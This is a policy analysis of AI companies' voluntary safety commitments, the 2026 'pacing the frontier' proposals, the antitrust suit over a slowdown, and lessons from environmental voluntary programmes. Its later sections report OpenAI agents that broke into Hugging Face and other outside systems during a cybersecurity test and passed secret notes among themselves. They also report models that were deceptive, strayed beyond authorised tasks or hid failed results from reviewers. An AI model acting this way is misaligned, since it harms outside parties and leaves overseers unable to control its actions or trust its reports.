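Reputation depends on what customers can learn. In *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, Cavaliere (1999) modelled a monopolist whose customers care about the environmental quality of its products. The monopolist has a reason to let quality slip in a single round of trade, but over repeated rounds it may gain by building a good reputation. AI companies sell subscriptions, so they deal with the same customers every month. But those customers learn much more about a model's speed and accuracy than about how well the company protects the model's weights.

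A company also has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects competition to end soon. If its leaders believe that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the industry, they may not care much what customers think of them five years later.

A government can add rewards that the formula leaves out. Innes and Sam (2008) describe two voluntary programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the first, the agency promised companies that enforcement would be the same whether or not they took part. In the later one, Performance Track, it offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. AI regulators could similarly offer less paperwork to companies that keep their promises. But a company might collect the reward for joining and then do little, while officials watch it less closely.

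### What a rival can take

A cautious company may also lose business. Suppose that extra safety testing delays a model by two months and its developer loses 15 in sales to a competitor. Keeping the promise now costs 45, which is more than the 32 the company expects to lose by breaking it, or even the 40 it would lose if it were certain to be caught. In this example, better monitoring of the company wouldn't make the promise worth keeping, but a rule that delayed its rivals equally would.

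Companies also benefit from one another's good behaviour. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that will face a tax unless its total emissions fall to a target. Each company would like the others to make the cuts, yet a subgroup still has a reason to make them. Microsoft and Amazon would similarly benefit if the White House accord headed off a law, although they did not sign it. But catastrophic risk does not add up the way emissions do, because cuts by a few companies can meet a whole industry's target, while a few careful AI developers can't make up for one that builds a system nobody can control.

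Whether rivals could agree to slow down depends on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The table shows how one company might value each outcome, and how those values would differ if its leaders feared the race itself. The numbers are again illustrative.

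| What happens | Winning matters most | Leaders fear the race |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 2 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the company races even if its rival is certain to slow down, because 4 is better than 3. Only a penalty would stop it. In the right-hand column, the company prefers to slow down if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Companies with these preferences could slow down without the threat of a penalty if they could talk to each other and check each other's work.

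At least one developer has described its preferences in the second way. The legal publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if the other frontier developers verifiably did so. However, a company can easily say this while its rivals are racing, because it does not yet have to do anything.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

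In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training. Altman then said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group. They did not ask their employers to slow down at once. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of capability.

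Amodei, who had signed the statement, proposed a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a misaligned group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

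1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

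In the formula, evaluators raise the chance of detection, and coordination keeps a careful company from losing business to its rivals. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the evaluators were to have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Musk posted that "Dario is right".

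The quick agreement on evaluators suggests that public promises can put pressure on competitors. But evaluators alone do not slow a company down much. Neither Altman nor Musk accepted a specific limit on how fast their companies would improve their models, which would constrain them more.

Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable way to persuade other companies to join, but it also means a company could support the plan for entirely selfish reasons.

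### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that subscribers will get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would if they competed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press).

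The case rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally slow down by itself, but it may break the law if it agrees with a competitor that both will. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, without leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They seek a court order to stop the alleged agreement and treble damages (three times the harm they can prove).

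Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Companies therefore have a strong reason to say nothing about such risks, because asking for permission may give their opponents evidence.

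The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. When Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, he endorsed an opinion but did not say what OpenAI would delay or build more slowly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, helped the plaintiffs' case on 15 September when he confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Much depends on what the companies discussed, because sharing ways to test a model is very different from agreeing when to release one.

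Good intentions might not protect the companies either. According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was the danger. The AI companies' best reply is probably that customers want safe products, so joint safety work improves what they buy. This argument is much stronger for a shared test than for a shared delay.

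Others suspected the companies' motives. Giving his personal opinion, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration, that the companies wanted protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

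Meanwhile, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to "work together" to eliminate the risk of catastrophe. If a company follows this advice, state legislators can't protect it from a federal antitrust claim.

### What officials can do without Congress

Officials who convene talks between rivals can keep a record and steer the discussion away from prices and customers, but their presence does not make an agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies that had worked together to raise petrol prices would not have been immune even if government employees had tacitly approved. The same would apply if the signatories of the White House accord used their regular meetings on safety standards to agree on a slower pace.

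Antitrust agencies can also explain what they consider lawful. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An antitrust reform proposal in *Lawfare* would have the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance that they will apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety research. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies are already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, which gives them an opportunity to do this.

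A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. Neither prevents a private lawsuit, so a letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, although a judge might have found it persuasive.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked its panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that if agencies could weigh safety against competition, they might soon weigh other political goals too. A third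 preferred regulation in advance, because the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

The Chamber published a selection of anonymous answers, so they show the range of arguments better than how common each one is. Competition law specialists may also worry more about cartels than AI experts would. Still, their main point, that much useful safety work does not need an exemption, is persuasive. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

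The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies want to do together:

| Joint action | Antitrust risk | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a legislature for a law | Very low, since courts protect joint lobbying | Nothing further needed |
| Share warnings about dangerous capabilities | Fairly low | Agency guidance |
| Write common safety tests | Moderate if the tests could shut out smaller rivals | An open standards body, a business review letter |
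| Agree to delay models or limit training | High | A statutory exemption, or a law that imposes the limit |

Fear of the law can still discourage the safer kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint testing and information sharing even when the benefits are clear. Antitrust guidance would help most here, because it costs little and the companies probably already have a good legal case.

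### What would need a statute

Only Congress can reliably protect companies from private antitrust suits over an agreement to slow down. It has already given joint research ventures partial protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. A pact to delay products is not joint research, so the companies would need broader protection.

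The Defense Production Act comes closer, because it allows the government to organise voluntary agreements between companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. It's uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify, and this administration seems unlikely to try one.

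A new antitrust exemption has some supporters in Congress. Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay. But Hawley told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. An American exemption would not cover Europe. According to Constantin, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

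If Congress were willing to pass a statute, it could also limit every developer directly. This would remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other. An antitrust exemption would be quicker to write and would let the companies adjust their limits as the technology changed, but the public would have to trust them to set strict enough limits.

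### Companies that ask for regulation

Some companies have asked for a law, even though the formula treats one as a cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect companies from liability.

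Rivalry can explain this. In the earlier example, a company that kept its promise when its rival did not lost 30 in direct costs and 15 to the rival. A law that imposed the same precautions on both companies might add 5 in paperwork but prevent the loss of 15. The careful company would prefer the law, so threatening to pass one would not push it to make a promise.

A company might also support regulation because the rules would hurt its competitors more. Innes and Sam list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary environmental action, and Ferguson's suspicion follows the same logic. The details of a proposal can help distinguish the two motives. Someone who wanted to protect a market leader would probably favour expensive licences for newcomers and a federal law that blocked stricter state laws. Amodei's position on states and liability suggests a different motive, although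 a large company could meet all five requirements more easily than a small one.

### Staff and belief

Employees can punish a company in ways the formula does not include. They can resign, refuse job offers or tell outsiders about a broken promise, and companies compete fiercely for the few people who can build frontier models. If a breach meant losing staff worth 20 on top of the 40 the company already risked, the expected penalty at a detection rate of 0.8 would be 48, enough to make the company keep its promise even with 15 in business lost to a rival.

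Amodei says he deliberately uses this pressure by asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this usually has good effects but could mislead rivals. A candidate might praise whichever practice seems likely to please Anthropic, and a rival would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Amodei's claim also supports his own strategy as Anthropic's chief executive, and nobody has measured how often rivals respond.

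Staff pressure has limits. Many employees own shares and would lose money if a slowdown helped a competitor. Those who care most about safety may be the first to leave, and the remaining staff would be less likely to object.

The leaders of AI companies may also fear the catastrophe themselves. Unlike most polluters, who can live far from the rivers they pollute, they can't move away from a disaster that affects everyone. If avoiding the danger is worth 15 to them, a promise that costs 45 has a net cost to them of 30, and they keep it at a detection rate of 0.8. OpenAI's decision to pause training after the Hugging Face attack may be an example, though the company also had good commercial reasons to stop, because it had a serious security failure to fix.

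Sincere belief can also lead a company to break its promises. Leaders who think that superintelligence is coming anyway, and that their rivals are more reckless, may conclude that the safest course is to build it first. Amodei writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that even its best safety practices are far from adequate. A company that reasons this way could keep easy promises about testing but refuse to slow down when it matters most, while believing that it was protecting the public.

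## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

A company has most reason to keep a promise that is easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. AI companies' record since 2023 fits this pattern fairly well. They have published reports, joined forums and labelled AI-generated images, but they have disclosed much less about how they protect their models from theft. Several have also weakened or withdrawn promises to stop development if it became too dangerous.

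### Scores for the White House commitments

By the end of 2024, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had shown publicly that they were doing, on average, about 52% of what they had promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

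The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording. The promise on red teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company attacks its own models, whether outside experts do so too, and whether the tests cover all the dangers listed in the text. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. With this much disagreement, a company can probably find a reading that suits it.

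The average scores varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
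| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only two shared private information with the government |
| Red teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed danger |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

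The last result is the most worrying for catastrophic risk, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. One passage of the paper gives the average for this commitment as 23%, which is higher than the figure in the abstract. The averages differ because the paper gives Palantir, a software company, zero in some places and full marks in others.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the researchers scored them, so the first group's extra two months probably made little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. For example, a promise to protect model weights is barely relevant to a company that mostly uses other firms' models.

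Inflection's score suggests that the type of company matters more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July with the other early signatories but scored only 37%, much like the September group. The other six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 66%.

### What a disclosure score can miss

These scores measure what companies say about themselves. A company may do more than it discloses, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required it to publish anything. A developer that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret would score zero, and so would one that briefed officials privately. Secrecy is reasonable for some security measures, but five companies published something about how they protect their weights, so the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the other 11.

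A company may also do less than its documents suggest. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what would be enough. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes a similar complaint about companies that report thorough red teaming: "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming".

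Companies can be generous when they assess their own compliance. Meta counted publishing material about its models as keeping its promise to share information, but the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic has a better approach, a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about it. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept them all, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

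### Who published a safety framework

The main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has done it. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (China), Mistral (France), the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Inflection (United States). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the 11 American signatories had therefore kept the promise, but none of the three Chinese ones had. American companies probably face more pressure from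 journalists and researchers who read such documents.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, under which developers give a framework to regulators, so it may have an unpublished one.

Some of the published frameworks also lack the most important part, which is the conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment. The companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had neither. On a strict reading, fewer than a third of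 the signatories had done what they promised, even before some of them weakened their frameworks in 2026.

### How good the frameworks are

Two groups have rated the frameworks, and both found them lacking. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

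The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. The table shows their grades for safety frameworks alone, on a scale from A to F.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
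| xAI | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The median score in the first study was 18%. The standard is severe, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took nuclear operators decades. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limit.

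Both ratings may be biased. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came third, with 24%. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the institute's panellists are prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models openly. The two groups still agree on which companies are strongest. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, mainly because Stelling and colleagues counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, and Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary wording.

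Some companies have replaced precise promises with vaguer ones. Google DeepMind's second framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the rate of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The third version compares progress with "historical rates" instead. It also allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

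xAI went further. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised to share such results. A change of this kind might reflect a better understanding of the tests, but xAI gave outsiders no way to tell.

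### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models then available, without publishing any information about its safety tests. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. On 9 April *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the White House and at international summits. Google published a model card later that month.

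In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked for a definite timetable for future safety reports. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model.

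Google could have kept its promise to test the model but broken its promise to report on it. The 2023 commitments called for a report on each significant new model, but they set no deadline and did not specify whether an experimental release counted. Google's interpretation that it did not is hard to defend, because calling a model experimental does not change the risk once anyone can use it. That interpretation would let a company postpone any safety report by calling its product an experiment. Requiring the report on the day of public release would have settled the dispute and added little work for Google if it had already finished the tests.

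### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic described its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it released a third version that, according to Stelling and colleagues, removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Anthropic replaced them with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

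Anthropic's earlier policy was less absolute than it sounded, because it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's reasoning was that this would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2026 revision turned that limited exception into something closer to the general rule.

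Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its revision at length. The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach if it does so publicly, so the revision followed the procedure. But it's hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals were doing.

The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company might only hand the lead to less careful ones. Rigid rules can also distort a company's assessment of risk, because its managers have a strong reason to reinterpret a test result that would force them to stop work. But a promise that lapses when competitors pull ahead will lapse in the situation it was meant for. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

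The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a slowdown, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. If each company makes its standards depend on the others', one company that lowers its standards allows all the rest to do the same. The companies have in effect admitted that they cannot keep a promise to pause on their own, which strengthens the case for a rule that applies to all of them.

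### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began inside a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of test that OpenAI had promised the White House it would run. The AI agents planted a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes data, then moved through the company's internal systems. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI then said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 21 July 2026).

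On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been exchanging notes for months before the hack. The agents also entered other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company.

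It is hard to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. Most of the commitments concern what a company should do by the time it releases a model, and this harm happened earlier. OpenAI's framework requires appropriate security controls during the development of models with "high" capabilities, but its strictest rules for development begin only at the "critical" level. OpenAI also reported, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's index, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

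According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company therefore protected the public better from its finished products than from its more dangerous experiments. It has since planned tighter network controls, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

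The monitoring raised an alarm, but OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to respond by stopping the test or telling someone independent. An outside audit could find such a gap before it leads to an accident, provided the auditor can examine internal experiments as well as released models.

### Releases that companies held back

Two months later OpenAI gave up a planned release for the sake of safety. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in September 2026, following a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

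OpenAI's decision to wait is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real commercial cost. It was competing with Anthropic and Google for the same customers, and no regulator had ordered the delay. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system. It did not release a successor with extra safeguards to the general public until June.

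It's less clear that OpenAI acted because of a promise to a government. It applied its own standards, and it had just suffered a humiliating security failure with models that exceeded their instructions. Another incident could have brought lawsuits or legislation, so it might have shelved the model even if it had signed nothing. The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and AISI found that this model still hid failed results from reviewers.

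Both companies postponed a release, which is easier than stopping development. A developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research while working on safeguards. If the main danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research inside the laboratory, as AISI warned in November, postponing a release does little to reduce it. OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face attack, but it was responding to an accident rather than to a threshold it had set in advance.

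### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that also help their business. All 16 White House signatories described their models' capabilities, which is a form of advertising. Joining a forum is almost as easy, and it lets a company learn what its rivals are doing. Companies are next most likely to keep promises to publish a document, particularly if there is a deadline and someone tracks who misses it.

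Companies keep their commitments less well when the work is expensive and hard to see, as with protecting model weights, or when it invites outsiders to find embarrassing faults. Their promises to stop if models become too dangerous are the least reliable. Companies made these promises readily in 2023 and 2024, because they gave up almost nothing by making them while the dangerous thresholds were far away. As models came closer to the thresholds, keeping the promises was likely to require giving up more, and the leading developers made them conditional.

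Companies may also look better at publishing than at protecting weights partly because outsiders can see only the publishing.

### Whether the promises changed anything

None of these studies can show that a commitment caused a company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had disclosed by one date and had no comparable score from before July 2023. Some companies would have tested their models anyway, to avoid selling a faulty product. A review after the first year, summarised in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), found that the companies were doing more red teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

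The Seoul commitments provide somewhat better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, but the other nine companies with frameworks published their first ones afterwards, and all nine had signed the commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, did not sign, and neither has published a framework.

That is what one would expect if the promise worked, but also if companies that were willing to write a framework were more willing to sign. Three Chinese developers signed without publishing anything. New laws also make the promise's effect harder to isolate. California and the European Union both adopted rules on safety frameworks in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions that the leading companies have published since then to the approaching legal deadlines. The Seoul promise probably led some companies to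 publish sooner, but nobody has measured how much sooner.

Researchers could use the White House accord of September 2026 for a better study. They could record how its six signatories and two companies that did not sign, Microsoft and Amazon, behave now and in a year, then compare how much each group has changed. Comparing changes instead of a single set of scores would account for some companies having been more careful to begin with. Eight companies is still a small sample, and Microsoft and Amazon might also hire auditors if their customers began to expect it, which would make the accord look less effective than it was.

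## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Researchers know much more about the effects of voluntary programmes at American factories than about the effects of AI companies' promises. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports on the toxic chemicals that manufacturing plants release. Plants above a certain size must file these reports whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare companies that joined with those that didn't.

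### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could suffer for its competitors' accidents. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

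Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out activities but not to achieve specific results. A company had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose its own target, and a plan to use less office paper could have qualified. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

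King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether a voluntary programme could work without penalties. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical release by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a typical plant of the same size in the same line of business would have released, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

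Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test relied on the few companies that joined late or left early. The study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not make its members better, but only weak evidence that it made them worse. Toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the decade, so anyone who looked only at the members would probably have seen falling pollution and credited the programme.

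King and Lenox blame opportunism. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and membership made them look responsible to people who could not check. A company under less pressure may then make less effort. The companies were also trying to protect a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion as well as by changing what factories do. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may instead have reported their releases more accurately and so looked dirtier than they were.

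The industry later added some outside checks. In reply to the research, the industry said it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives to ask them to cut releases of 17 dangerous chemicals. It wanted national releases to fall from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed to take part, a minority of those invited, but they accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and no penalty for dropping out. It offered publicity, technical information and certificates.

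Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the EPA measured the reduction from 1988, so it included three years of cuts that companies made before they could join. Economists asked whether the companies that joined cut more than they would have otherwise.

In an early study, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) concluded that joining the programme led to a statistically significant fall in chemical companies' toxic releases between 1991 and 1993, after accounting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Joining also reduced companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they spent real money on it.

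Later researchers mostly found less. Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study found that in most industries participation did not lower releases, according to a review by Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups and attributed the decline to a trend that was independent of the programme. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna wrote the 1999 study.)

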